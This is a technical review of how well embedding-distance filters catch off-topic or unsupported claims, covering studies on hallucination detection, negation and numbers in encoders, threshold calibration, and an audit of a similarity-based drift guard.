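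A further experiment used 150 on-topic questions and 150 messages from 4chan. The researchers trained a detector on the projected embeddings, with model-written attacks as the off-topic examples. It caught only 48 of the 4chan messages and wrongly rejected 16 of the on-topic questions. The model-written attacks seem to have been a poor substitute for real off-topic messages here. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job, caught 89 and wrongly rejected 24, but it took about three seconds per question, while the detector took a few hundred-thousandths of a second.

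### What carries over to outputs

The calculation is the same for claims and questions, so a filter could use it to check whether outputs are on topic. The labelled examples would also have to be outputs, because both the selection of components and the vote depend on them.

Questions need checking as well as outputs, because an off-topic question can get an on-topic answer. Suppose someone asks an Apollo 11 assistant which phone to buy, and the model draws on its retrieved documents to reply with a fact about the lunar module's computer. The reply is close to the store and may be true, but it doesn't help the person who asked. The ratings in *Knowing When Not to Answer* fit this pattern. On a five-point scale, people rated answers to off-topic COVID-19 questions lower for relevance than answers to on-topic ones (4.37 against 4.71), but about the same for correctness (4.38 against 4.43).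 Outputs still need a filter for the opposite case, where the question is on topic but the answer is not.

The projection is probably a bad idea for checking support. It keeps the directions in which the documents differ most, or those that best separate subjects. Changing a landing date from 1968 to 1969 is unlikely to move a claim's embedding mainly along either kind of direction.

### The step from one sentence to the next

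Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, test support with a different kind of distance. The researchers, who work at Oracle, compare the *step* between two sentences with the steps that a trusted collection of text takes from similar starting points. For sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$, the step is

$$D=e(s_2)-e(s_1).$$

The program finds up to ten stored sentences near $s_1$ and looks up the step from each to the sentence that follows it. It averages these steps, giving nearer sentences more weight, to get an expected step $\mu$. It also measures their spread $\sigma_i$ in each coordinate $i$. The score is

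$$\zeta=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\frac{D_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right|,$$

taken over the $k=50$ coordinates, out of 1,024, where the actual and expected steps differ most. The expected steps at all points make up what the paper calls the Concept Field.

In an example with two coordinates, if nearby steps average (0.2, 0.1) with a spread of 0.05 in each coordinate, and the new step is (0.3, 0.1), the deviations divided by the spread are 2 and 0, and $\zeta$ is 1. A low score counts as grounded, a high one as ungrounded, and one between two thresholds as "unsure". Dividing by the spread makes the score stricter where the stored text always continues in the same way.

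Kersting and colleagues compare this with three simpler scores. Two find the nearest stored sentence and measure the distance between its step and the new step, one with Euclidean distance and the other with cosine distance. The third embeds both sentences together as one text, without using steps, and measures the cosine distance to the closest stored pair, much like the closest-fact rule.

### Rewritten federal regulations

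The main test uses the US Code of Federal Regulations from 2000 to 2025, about 70 million sentences. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rewrote the second sentence of sampled pairs. In the good examples it changed the wording slightly, and in the bad ones it contradicted or distorted the meaning. The test set had about 16,000 of each. The researchers chose thresholds that gave the best results on this set with half of the pairs decided:

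| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Field | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Nearest step, Euclidean | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| Nearest step, cosine | 0.991 | 0.930 | 0.960 | 0.973 |
| Sentence pair, cosine | 0.998 | 0.751 | 0.857 | 0.919 |

Precision is the share of rejections that were right. Recall is the share of off-topic or ungrounded pairs that the method rejected, counting only the pairs it decided. The Concept Field had much higher recall than the sentence-pair method, but Euclidean distance to the nearest step did just as well, without any averaging or measure of spread.

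The design of the test explains why. The first sentence stayed unchanged, so its nearest stored neighbour was normally the original sentence itself, at distance zero. Write $s_2'$ for the rewritten second sentence. The difference between the new step and the stored one is then

$$\big(e(s_2')-e(s_1)\big)-\big(e(s_2)-e(s_1)\big)=e(s_2')-e(s_2).$$

The first sentence cancels out, leaving the ordinary distance between the rewritten sentence and its original. The Concept Field score is largely a rescaled version of that distance. The sentence-pair method compares two embeddings that both include the unchanged sentence, so the change has less effect on the distance. The result is therefore better evidence for comparing one sentence at a time than for comparing steps. In normal use, a claim doesn't come with the exact sentence that precedes its source in the store.

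The bad examples were also fairly easy to detect, as Kersting and colleagues acknowledge. One rewritten sentence has a fee appearing in "mysterious, almost mythical circumstances", wording that is rare in regulations.

Each method left half of the pairs undecided, but not the same half, which further complicates the comparison. Bad pairs made up 71% of those the Concept Field decided and 31% of those the sentence-pair method decided. Of all the bad pairs, decided or not, the Concept Field rejected about 65% and the sentence-pair method about 22%. But the Concept Field also wrongly rejected 316 good pairs, compared with 6 for the sentence-pair method. AUROC avoids this problem because it uses every scored pair, and the gap in AUROC is smaller (0.984 against 0.919).

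### Answers from a real model

In a more realistic test, Kersting and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write a question about each of 1,000 passages from the 2016 regulations. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B answered without seeing the passage, and the larger model judged whether the passage supported the answer. Excluding partly supported answers left 829, of which 714 were unsupported. When the methods classified half of these answers and left the rest undecided, F1 was about 0.84 for the Concept Field and 0.86 for the sentence-pair method.

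These scores are worse than they look, because calling all 829 answers bad would give a precision of 714/829 = 0.86 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.93. That baseline covers every answer, though, while the reported scores cover only the decided half, where the share of bad answers may have been lower. The fairest baseline would call every answer in that half bad, but the paper doesn't give the number that were.

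In the worst case for this crude rule, all 115 good answers would be in the decided half, which is about 415 of the 829. The other 300 would be bad, and calling all 415 bad would have an F1 of 0.84. So the Concept Field could at best have tied with this rule, which ignores the text. The sentence-pair method would beat it only if at least 102 of the 115 good answers were in its decided half, which is unlikely unless it singled out good answers remarkably well.

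In a smaller test, three reviewers labelled 160 of the answers without seeing the model's verdicts. Excluding the partly supported answers left 132. On these, the Concept Field had an AUROC of 0.559, which is not clearly better than guessing, and the sentence-pair method had 0.685. When they decided about half of the answers, both methods wrongly rejected around 94% of the supported ones among them. Their F1 scores were still 0.850 and 0.857 because they also rejected nearly all of the bad answers. Kersting and colleagues conclude that neither method is a strong detector on its own.

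GPT-OSS-120B, judging the same answers, accepted 97% of the supported ones and had an F1 of 0.993, with 84% of cases decided. Its task was easier in one respect, because it was given the relevant passage, while the sentence-pair method had to find a match among about 1.5 million pairs. The Concept Field had a different disadvantage, because it scored the step from a question to its answer, and regulations are rarely written as questions and answers.

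### A threshold of 0.20 in one corpus and 0.42 in another

Kersting and colleagues also used the scores to detect text that is new to a collection of English-language books from Project Gutenberg. The new text came from ten recently added books. For comparison, they used French, Russian and Spanish translations of works already in the collection. SONAR, their encoder, should place a translation close to its original.

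The best cosine distance threshold for single sentence pairs was 0.42, compared with 0.20 for the answers about regulations. A threshold of 0.20 would have flagged far too much in the books, since the average distance was at least 0.30 for every translation. Even 0.42 separated the pairs poorly, catching 940 of 1,000 new pairs but also flagging 600 of 1,000 translated ones. The average distance also varied widely between translations. For H. G. Wells's *The First Men in the Moon*, it was 0.300 in Spanish, 0.472 in Russian and 0.494 in French.

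The researchers present stable thresholds as an advantage of the Concept Field. On rewritten pairs, its two thresholds were nearly the same for regulations (1.0 and 3.75) and books (1.2 and 3.7). But the more realistic tests used thresholds of 0.85 and 1.55 for the answers about regulations and a single threshold of 2.1 for the books. The Concept Field was also less accurate than the three simpler scores on the rewritten book pairs, with an AUROC of 0.958 compared with 0.999 for each of them.

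The right threshold can depend as much on the kind of error as on the subject. Sinha calibrated a score that combines embedding distance, an entailment score and word-level overlap, setting the threshold to catch 95% of each kind of bad answer. The threshold was 0.474 when the bad answers came from other questions, and 0.060 when a model had written plausible wrong ones. The plausible answers had an average score of 0.332, so a filter using the 0.474 threshold would have accepted most of them.

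### "Not enough evidence" below 0.82

Upravitelev, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic Filtering Heuristics For Efficient Claim Verification*, built a distance filter into a fact-checking system for a shared task at FEVER, a workshop on automated fact-checking. The system had to label real-world claims as supported, refuted, lacking evidence or facing conflicting evidence. It searched a collection of web text for the ten closest pieces of evidence and then applied two rules:

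- If the closest piece had a cosine similarity below 0.82, the verdict was "not enough evidence".
- If the variance of the ten similarities was above 0.0007, the verdict was "conflicting evidence".

If neither rule applied, a language model chose between supported and refuted.

The low-similarity rule produced 8 verdicts, of which 1 was right. The variance rule produced 26, of which 2 (about 8%) were right. Picking claims at random would have done about as well, since conflicting cases made up 7% to 8% of the set. Most of the wrong verdicts were on claims that the evidence refuted. The researchers had tuned both thresholds on these same claims, so the rules would probably do no better on new ones.

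A sentence that confirms a claim and one that denies it usually share most of their words, so both are close to the claim. The variance rule was based on the idea that similarities vary more when the evidence conflicts, but a high variance more likely means that some of the ten pieces of evidence are less relevant than others.

The system did better without the filters. Its score on the task's older measure, which counts both the verdict and the evidence, rose from 0.572 to 0.608 when the language model labelled every claim as supported or refuted and never used the two rarer verdicts. Removing the filters also cut the time per claim slightly, from 4.83 seconds to 4.68.

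Grouping the evidence helped much more. The system joined web text into sets of four consecutive sentences, and without this step the score fell from 0.572 to 0.452. Sentences from web pages often depend on the ones around them for names and dates. Grouping would help less in a fact store whose entries each name their subject, and it would bring back the dilution problem of long units.

### A detector that may recognise the author

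In *Hallucination Detection*, Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025) compare a new answer with earlier answers labelled right or wrong, rather than with a store of facts. They asked Llama 2 and Llama 3 the same 64 questions about events between September 2022 and September 2023. Llama 2's training data ended before that period, so they counted all of its answers as hallucinated. They counted all of Llama 3's answers as correct, although they acknowledge that a few may not have been.

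Their program extracts one to ten keywords from an answer, embeds them, and measures the distances to all the earlier answers in both groups. It then estimates which group's typical pattern of distances fits better. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Of the many combinations of settings tried, the best reached 66%, and others were as low as 47%.

Even the 66% is hard to interpret, because every answer labeled "hallucinated" came from one model and every answer labeled "correct" came from the other. The program may have learned to tell Llama 2's style from Llama 3's. Ricco and colleagues find that answers from the same model tend to be closer to each other than to answers from a different model. A fairer test would use right and wrong answers from the same model.

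### The wrong answers that lie far away

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on which errors distance can catch. Many benchmarks get their wrong answers by prompting a model to write something false, and Marín suspects that such answers carry traces of the instruction. For comparison, a person without expert knowledge answered 212 questions in fields such as medicine, finance and programming, working from memory and making something up when necessary. The paper pairs each invented answer with a correct one of similar length.

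The test counts how often the correct answer is closer to the question than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Across four encoders, the results were:

| Source of the wrong answers | Correct answer closer |
|---|---|
| HaluEval, a benchmark of ChatGPT-written errors | 88–97% |
| A language model, on the 212 questions | 73–76% |
| A person, on the 212 questions | 69–78% |

An entailment model scored only 57.5% on the person's answers, though it had no source text to compare them with. Distance to a question also differs from distance to a fact store. But the drop from the benchmark to the 212 questions suggests that a filter's high score on prompted errors does little to predict how it will do on other errors.

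Similarity scores here also depend on the encoder. In HaluEval, the correct and wrong answers to a question had an average similarity of 0.10 with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.78 with gte-small. The FEVER filter used gte-base, from the same family as gte-small, so its threshold of 0.82 was probably less strict than it looks.

The detection rate for the person's errors was 87.8% in fields that explain how things work, but only 56.9% in fields where answers follow a fixed template. A wrong answer about how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works might describe the repair of misfolded proteins. Terms like "chaperones" and "refolding" don't belong in a description of cutting DNA, so they shift the answer's embedding. In a template field, a wrong explanation of the database command `GROUP BY` can have the same structure and vocabulary as the right one and differ only in the function it describes.

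Distance is more likely to catch a bad claim when a correction would replace more of its wording. An off-topic claim has little in common with anything in the store, so it is the easiest to catch. The protein answer about CRISPR would need an almost complete rewrite, and it should lie some way from a stored fact about cutting DNA. But if a claim about a retirement account gives the wrong withdrawal tax, the correction may change only one number, so the claim will probably pass.

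## False claims that lie close to true facts

The claim that Eagle touched down on the Moon on July 20, 1968 is one digit away from being true. For a filter to reject it and still accept a loosely worded true claim, changing that digit must move the embedding farther than changing the verb or word order does. The usual training of encoders does little to produce this behavior.

### What training rewards

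Encoders learn a word's meaning from the words around it, an idea linguists call the distributional hypothesis. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) use this to explain the high similarity between sentences like "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". The years 1968 and 1969 also appear among nearly the same words, since both follow the names of months and turn up in accounts of the Apollo programme. In an example from Marín, "Sydney" and "Canberra" fit equally well as answers to a question about Australia's capital, so their embeddings should relate to the question's embedding in much the same way. Marín presents this as a working hypothesis and does not prove it for every encoder.

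Training an encoder on matched pairs could correct the problem but rarely does. The encoder has to place a search query closer to its own article than to the other texts in the same batch. If those texts are about unrelated subjects such as tax law and football, it can do this by matching the subject and ignoring the year. It would need to use the year only if the batch also contained a copy of the right article with a wrong date, and ordinary text collections contain few such copies.

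Averaging the token vectors shrinks the difference further. Suppose that a sentence has $n$ tokens whose vectors have length 1, that any two of them have cosine similarity $\rho$, and that someone swaps one token for another that is equally similar to all of them. The cosine distance between the two sentence averages is

$$\frac{1-\rho}{n\,(1+(n-1)\rho)}.$$

With $\rho=0.5$, the similarity to the original sentence after the swap is 0.994 for a 12-token sentence and 0.998 for a 24-token sentence. Doubling the length cuts the distance to about a quarter. With real encoders, the swap moves the embedding somewhat further, because the new token also changes the vectors of the tokens around it.

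Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, chose a small encoder that uses the last token's vector instead, to avoid this dilution. Before further training, the encoder still gave passages with one altered fact an average similarity of 0.992 to the originals.

### Wrong numbers, wrong names and "not"

Adeola's test set has 8,327 passages from encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and reasoning exercises. A language model wrote two versions of each. One kept the facts but changed the style, and the other kept the wording but changed one fact, for instance by replacing magnesium with beryllium. The encoder placed the false copy closer to the original in 99.58% of cases. The test is harsh because the true rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals. But even in the quarter of cases with the least added text,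 the true rewrite was on average 0.12 less similar to the original than the false copy was.

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested how well 13 encoders handle numbers, using 1,000 finance questions. For example, one question is who owns over 15% of a company, and the two candidate answers give Alice a 20% stake or a 5% stake. Averaged over all number formats, the encoders placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on decimals such as 0.8, at 62%. On four-digit numbers they averaged 50.0%, and even Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large encoder built on a language model, scored only 52.3%.

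This evidence bears only indirectly on the Apollo claim, even though a year is a four-digit number. Deng and colleagues left out dates, and their questions require comparing the sizes of numbers. A filter only has to detect that two numbers differ, which is easier.

Negation can have little effect on an embedding even in very short texts, where there are few other words to dilute it. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports that a medical version of EmbeddingGemma gave a similarity of 0.96 between "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour", and 0.97 between "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes". The general-purpose encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 separated the pairs better, with similarities of 0.87 and 0.56, but the researchers chose the medical encoder for their project because it handled medical terms well.

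Kersting and colleagues give a longer example, a 44-word sentence from the federal regulations stating that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. A version with "may very well be available" has a similarity of 0.96 to the original, and one with "may not be available" has 0.98. The negated version is therefore half as far from the original in cosine distance as the emphatic one. That may partly be because the negation adds one word and the emphasis adds two.

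Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, starts from the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Of nine encoders, eight placed its negation closer than a good paraphrase, and the ninth had a tie. The table puts these cases side by side, along with an example from Truong and colleagues in which "Global warming is a hoax" is closer to "Global warming is real" than a sentence that affirms it:

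| Original (encoder) | Similarity of a version with about the same meaning | Similarity of a version with a changed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Funding may be available (SONAR) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity (bge-base-en-v1.5) | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Global warming is real (all-mpnet-base-v2) | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Average of Adeola's 8,327 passages (F2LLM-v2-80M) | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Single examples like these make encoders look worse than they usually are. When Cao tested many sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated as only roughly equivalent, the result was close to chance. However, *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) measured average angles between sentence embeddings and found that negated sentences lay closer to the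 original than paraphrases did in six of seven models. With the encoder SBERT, the average angle was 38° for negated sentences and 43° for paraphrases.

Part of the gap comes from how people build these comparisons. According to *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), adding "not" keeps all the other words while a paraphrase replaces many, so comparisons that ignore this difference make encoders seem less sensitive to negation than they are. The point is fair, but it doesn't help a filter much, because a live filter has to handle both true claims in new words and false claims that copy the store's wording.

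### Teaching an encoder to notice

Truong and colleagues retrained all-mpnet-base-v2 on about 31,000 sentences. GPT-3.5 wrote four negated versions of each, using "not", words like "no" or "never", prefixes like "non-", or an opposite word. It also wrote two hedged versions with expressions like "probably". Training moved the embeddings of the hedged versions closer to the original's and those of the negated versions further away.

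Afterwards, the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. On NevIR, a benchmark where the encoder must match each of two contrasting queries to the right document, the success rate rose from 8.1%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, to 40.6%. But the change also lowered the average retrieval score on a large standard benchmark from 43.1 to 35.8, and the average over all of that benchmark's tasks from 58.8 to 57.1.

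Training on the hedged examples could lead a fact filter to accept overstated claims. If the store records that a bridge will probably open in May, the claim that it *will* open in May overstates that fact, but this training brings the embeddings of the two sentences closer together.

Cao's method leaves the encoder alone and changes how much each dimension of the embedding counts. For a text $T$, a paraphrase $P$ and a negated version $N$, dimension $k$ contributes

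$$v_k=\frac{T_kP_k}{\|T\|\,\|P\|}-\frac{T_kN_k}{\|T\|\,\|N\|}$$

to the gap between the two similarities. A dimension in which the paraphrase agrees with the text and the negation doesn't has a large $v_k$. Cao averages $v_k$ over a set of examples and gives each dimension a weight proportional to $e^{a\bar v_k}$, where $\bar v_k$ is the average after rescaling and $a$ controls how strongly the weights differ.

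Across eight encoders, weighting the embeddings raised the share of paraphrases that scored closer to the original sentence than its negation did from 77.3% to 81.9%, but lowered agreement with human similarity ratings by about one point. On a harder benchmark that combines negation with antonyms, weights learned from 200 examples raised average accuracy from 59% to 74%. Developers can apply the weights to embeddings they already have, so a filter could use the plain vectors to find stored facts on the same topic as a claim and the weighted ones to check whether those facts support it.

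Neither method trains on wrong dates or names, but Adeola's method does. It uses about 67,000 passages, each with a true rewrite and a false copy. Before retraining, the true rewrite was closer than the false copy to the original passage in 0.42% of cases. After retraining, it was closer in 29.37%. The average similarity to the original was then higher for true rewrites (0.982) than for false copies (0.950), so some false copies must have moved a long way while most barely moved.

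The retrained encoder also became worse at other things that a filter needs:

- It penalises omissions. One news summary about the footballer Yoshinori Muto got full marks for consistency from human experts, but its similarity to the article fell from 0.91 to 0.45, apparently because it left out details.
- Shared names can outweigh false statements about them. A summary of an article about Liverpool's players made false claims about one of them and drug use, and its similarity *rose* from 0.41 to 0.89.
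- When the encoder had to find texts with the same content in a large pool, the share of correct results fell from 98.8% to 88.4%.

A claim often states only part of a stored fact, so the first of these would cause false rejections all the time.

### Sinha's test

Sinha's study from December 2025 measures what near-misses do to a calibrated filter. It scores a whole answer against the retrieved documents in three ways, with higher scores for worse answers:

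1. The embedding score is the cosine distance from the answer to the closest document, which is the closest-fact rule applied to a whole answer.
2. For the entailment score, a classifier finds the document that best supports each sentence. The score is one minus the support for the worst-supported sentence.
3. The word-level score is the share of content words that have no similar word in the documents.

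The detector averages the three. Sinha then used conformal calibration on known bad answers to set a threshold that should catch 95% of them:

| Test set | Source of the bad answers | Catch rate | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answers to other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 94.5% | 88% |
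| WikiBio | GPT-3 biographies | 96.5% | 50% |

Answers swapped in from other questions are easy to catch because they usually name different people, places or things, even though Sinha took each one from the same broad field. Bad answers scored 0.493 on average and good ones 0.110, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03, and the two groups never overlapped.

On HaluEval, the embedding score alone also rejected every good answer. Replacing the encoder with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large made no difference. A stronger pair of entailment models rejected 57% of good answers while catching 93% of hallucinated ones. That is still poor, but it hardly fits the paper's summary that all such methods fail alike.

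### How bad is 100%?

Most of the 100% false rejection rate comes from requiring the filter to catch 95% of false claims. At that setting, even an uninformative score would reject 95% of true claims.

The HaluEval averages confirm that the score is nearly uninformative. Bad answers scored 0.332 on average with a standard deviation of 0.14, and good ones 0.302 with 0.12. If both groups followed normal curves, the AUROC would be

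$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.332-0.302}{\sqrt{0.14^2+0.12^2}}\right)=\Phi(0.163)\approx 0.565,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Catching 95% of the bad answers would require a threshold of 0.332 − 1.645 × 0.14 = 0.102, and about 95% of good answers score above that. (The paper puts the overlap between the groups at 28%. Normal curves with these averages and spreads would overlap by about 89%.)

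The normal approximation underestimates how many good answers the detector rejects at lower catch rates. When Sinha lowered the target catch rate to 80%, the detector still rejected 90% of good answers, while the normal curves predict about 78%. Presumably a group of bad answers scores very low, as near-copies of the source would, so catching 80% of bad answers requires a lower threshold than the curves predict.

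By the same standard, the 88% on RAGTruth is slightly better than guessing, but it is based on only 65 good answers. Its confidence interval runs from 77% to 94.5%, and guessing would give a result at the top of that range. The 50% on WikiBio is much better than guessing, but 92% of the 238 biographies were bad, so that figure is based on at most about 19 good ones.

Sinha also prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to judge whether HaluEval answers were faithful to their documents. It wrongly rejected 7% of good answers (11%, according to the appendix) but caught only 67% of bad ones. Sinha estimates that the embedding-based detector would have to reject about 78% of good answers to catch as many bad ones.

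### How far the result reaches

Sinha concludes that the signal exists but that embeddings "simply cannot access it". Marín's results on HaluEval's question-answering section contradict the strong form of this claim, since the plain cosine similarity between a question and an answer had an AUROC of 0.941. Marín attributes this score to traces of the prompting in ChatGPT's answers. The two studies also compare the answer with different texts, which may explain some of the difference in their results.

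On TruthfulQA, which pairs truthful answers with common misconceptions, the same measure had an AUROC of 0.365, so the false answer was usually closer to the question. An entailment model did even worse, at 0.311. A classifier trained on the full embeddings reached 0.731, but Marín attributes this to style, since the truthful answers tend to be longer and more cautious.

Sinha's argument about WikiBio is weaker than the main result. Bad answers score higher than good ones on both HaluEval and WikiBio, yet the paper describes the direction on WikiBio as "reversed". The gap is wider on WikiBio, where bad answers average 0.162 and good ones 0.066.

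Sinha argues from this contrast that embedding-based detection becomes less effective as language models improve. Sinha also read 30 bad answers from each set and found some support for this. Of GPT-3's answers, 73% involved invented biographical facts, while 87% of ChatGPT's were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences. But the GPT-3 set consists of biographies, and the ChatGPT set consists of responses it was instructed to get wrong, so the task and the instructions differ as well as the model. Because of these differences, and because it covers only two models, both old, the comparison can't establish a trend.

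Results with newer models are mixed. Marín prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write plausible wrong answers to the 212 questions that a person had also answered from memory. Depending on the encoder, the model's wrong answers averaged 0.86 to 0.96 in similarity to the correct ones, and the person's averaged 0.72 to 0.92. Although the model's errors were closer to the correct answers, similarity to the question identified the correct answer about equally often in both cases. In Kersting and colleagues' test on federal regulations, GPT-OSS-20B made mistakes without being prompted to, which is probably closer to real use. Cosine distance did not clearly outperform labeling every answer bad in that test.

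Sinha's detector also scores whole answers, which makes the task unnecessarily hard. Splitting answers into claims would help with an invented sentence, but much less with the wrong landing year, because that claim is already a single sentence.

### True claims that lie far from the store

Because embeddings respond more to wording than to facts, a filter also rejects true claims. With Adeola's original encoder, true rewrites had an average similarity of 0.83 and false copies 0.99. Any threshold between those values rejects the typical true rewrite and accepts the typical false copy, while a threshold below 0.83 accepts both.

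A claim can be fully supported and still have low similarity to the stored sentence because it says less. For example, a caption about a person in an orange shirt reaching up supports the claim that a person is reaching up. Adeola measured many such pairs from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled for entailment. Sentences that followed from their partner had an average similarity of only 0.52 with the original encoder, so a threshold of 0.80 would reject most of them. Contradictions averaged 0.30, so distance ranked the two groups correctly here. People wrote the contradictions in SNLI freely and usually changed more than one word.

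Adding other phrasings of each fact to the store would prevent some of these false rejections, but the claim with the wrong year would then have several close neighbours instead of one.

Unusual wording can make a text as distant from a collection as new content would be. In Kersting and colleagues' test on Project Gutenberg, a French translation of *Pride and Prejudice* had an average distance of 0.557 from the English collection, even though that collection contains the original. Four of the ten books that really were new to the collection were closer.

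True facts that the store lacks are the hardest case, because no rewording will bring them close to a stored fact. The Grumman sentence about Apollo 11 failed for this reason, and a correct report of an event after the last update would fail too. Kersting and colleagues treat large distances as a sign of fabrication in the regulations but as a sign of originality in the Gutenberg books. A filter that treats every distant claim as false will therefore tend to discard the true claims that would have added most to the store.

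## Auditing the filter and checking what it accepts

The claim with the 1968 landing date can pass a filter that did well in testing, because an ordinary test set may contain nothing like it. A developer can find this weakness by varying the meaning and wording of test claims separately. Developers usually address it by having a second program compare each accepted claim with the facts it matched.

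### A check that approved everything

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Scott Frias, August 2026) audits software that compares two texts by cosine similarity and acts at a fixed cut-off. One such program grades an answer as correct at a similarity of 0.8, and another drops a document as redundant at 0.95. The audit mainly examines a "drift guard" in a working agent system, which is meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same as the original. The guard raises the alarm when the similarity between the two falls below 0.60.

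Frias tested the guard on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that kept it, and the guard approved all of them. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in a rule about participants with chest tightness, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.9608. The lowest similarity among the 56 was 0.832, so none came close to being flagged.

A stricter cut-off would hardly have helped. Even with the cut-offs that worked best on the test data itself, Frias found a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of good items accepted and the share of bad items rejected) of at most 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. The guard did worst on weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should", and on altered quantities. For quantities, the AUROC was 0.160 on one test set and 0.067 on the other, so the altered versions usually scored as more similar than the faithful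 ones. Negations scored 0.433 and 0.442, close to guessing.

### Separating meaning from wording

Frias measured how much of the original wording reversals and full restatements keep, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap with the original sentence was about 0.72 for reversals and about 0.06 for full restatements. If a test set contains only these two kinds of rewrite, a low score could be due to either the meaning or the wording.

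Frias therefore wrote four versions of each original sentence, or anchor. Two keep its meaning, one in similar wording and one in different wording. The other two reverse or break its meaning, again with one in each kind of wording. Ten anchors for each of two tasks gave 80 pairs of an anchor and a version. Frias matched the word overlap for each anchor before using any encoder, so nobody could choose sentences by their similarity scores. Testing nine encoder configurations on both tasks gave 18 results.

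The unbalanced comparison uses only half of this material, the reversals in similar wording and the faithful versions in different wording. Its AUROC was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 cases and never above 0.040. An AUROC of 0.000 means that every reversal scored as more similar to its anchor than any faithful version did. The balanced comparison compares faithful versions with reversals only when their wording is about equally close to the anchor. With the same encoders, its AUROC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815.

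Some encoders do register when a claim is reversed, contrary to the view that embeddings cannot capture negation, but the larger effect of wording usually hides the change. When Frias compared full reversals with paraphrases at a matched overlap of about 0.72, the two best encoders, bge and mxbai, had AUROCs of 0.900 and 0.895 on one task and 0.790 and 0.820 on the other. The drift guard's own encoder scored 0.535 and 0.440, not much better than guessing even in this balanced comparison.

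Even when distance ranks claims well at matched wording, it doesn't provide a usable threshold. A live filter receives claims with both similar and different wording, and the best thresholds for the two differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median difference of 0.264. At five thresholds taken from real software and published advice, balanced accuracy had a median of 0.525 and never exceeded 0.700.

### Three repairs

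Frias tried three repairs on the project's own test set and on a set written separately:

| Repair | Own test set | Separate test set |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to mxbai, one of the best encoders in the audit | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine similarity with word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Replace similarity with an entailment model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

(The entailment figures are AUROCs and the others appear to be balanced accuracies. Guessing gives 0.5 on both.)

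Frias predicted that the combination with word overlap would reach at least 0.70 on the separate set. It probably fell short because the two sets used different amounts of rewording. Faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 with the original in one set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the other, so a rule that fit one author's rewrites did not work well on the other's. A team that tested only on its own examples would have released a filter that was barely better than chance.

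The samples are small, however. The project's own set had only five faithful rewrites, so changing the verdict on one of them moves balanced accuracy by ten points. The entailment model's confidence interval on the separate set runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model could still be a fairly useful checker. One annotator labelled the balanced set, which has only 10 pairs per cell, and a language model generated its texts in the style of short software and clinical instructions. The "separate author" was an isolated session rather than another person. The design of the audit is therefore more useful to other developers than its exact figures.

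### An audit for a fact store

To adapt the design, a developer can sample about 50 facts from all parts of the store and write four claims for each. Here are four for the stored fact that "the Apollo 11 lunar module, Eagle, landed on the Moon on July 20, 1969", with their word overlap in brackets:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The Apollo 11 lunar module, Eagle, arrived on the Moon on July 20, 1969. (0.85) | Eagle touched lunar soil in July 1969. (0.27) |
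| Unsupported | The Apollo 11 lunar module, Eagle, landed on the Moon on July 20, 1968. (0.85) | Eagle touched the lunar soil in July 1968. (0.25) |

The two claims in each column should have nearly the same overlap, which sometimes requires a small change in wording. For example, without the extra "the", the last claim's overlap would be 0.19.

Suppose an encoder gives the supported claims similarities of 0.97 and 0.78, and the unsupported ones 0.95 and 0.74. The supported claim scores higher in each column, so the encoder ranks the claims correctly when their wording is matched. If the test set contained only the 1968 claim at 0.95 and the loosely worded true claim at 0.78, the encoder would appear to score unsupported claims above supported ones. It would fail as a filter with either test set, because a threshold low enough to accept both supported claims also accepts the 1968 claim.

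The false claims should cover several kinds of error, including wrong numbers, swapped names and changed obligations. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested a fact-checking system that their company sells. On news summaries, it caught some errors that one of its component models had missed. Most of these were swapped sides, wrong times or quantities, or a writer's name that wasn't in the article. For Apollo 11, a claim with swapped names might say that Collins walked on the Moon while Armstrong flew Columbia.

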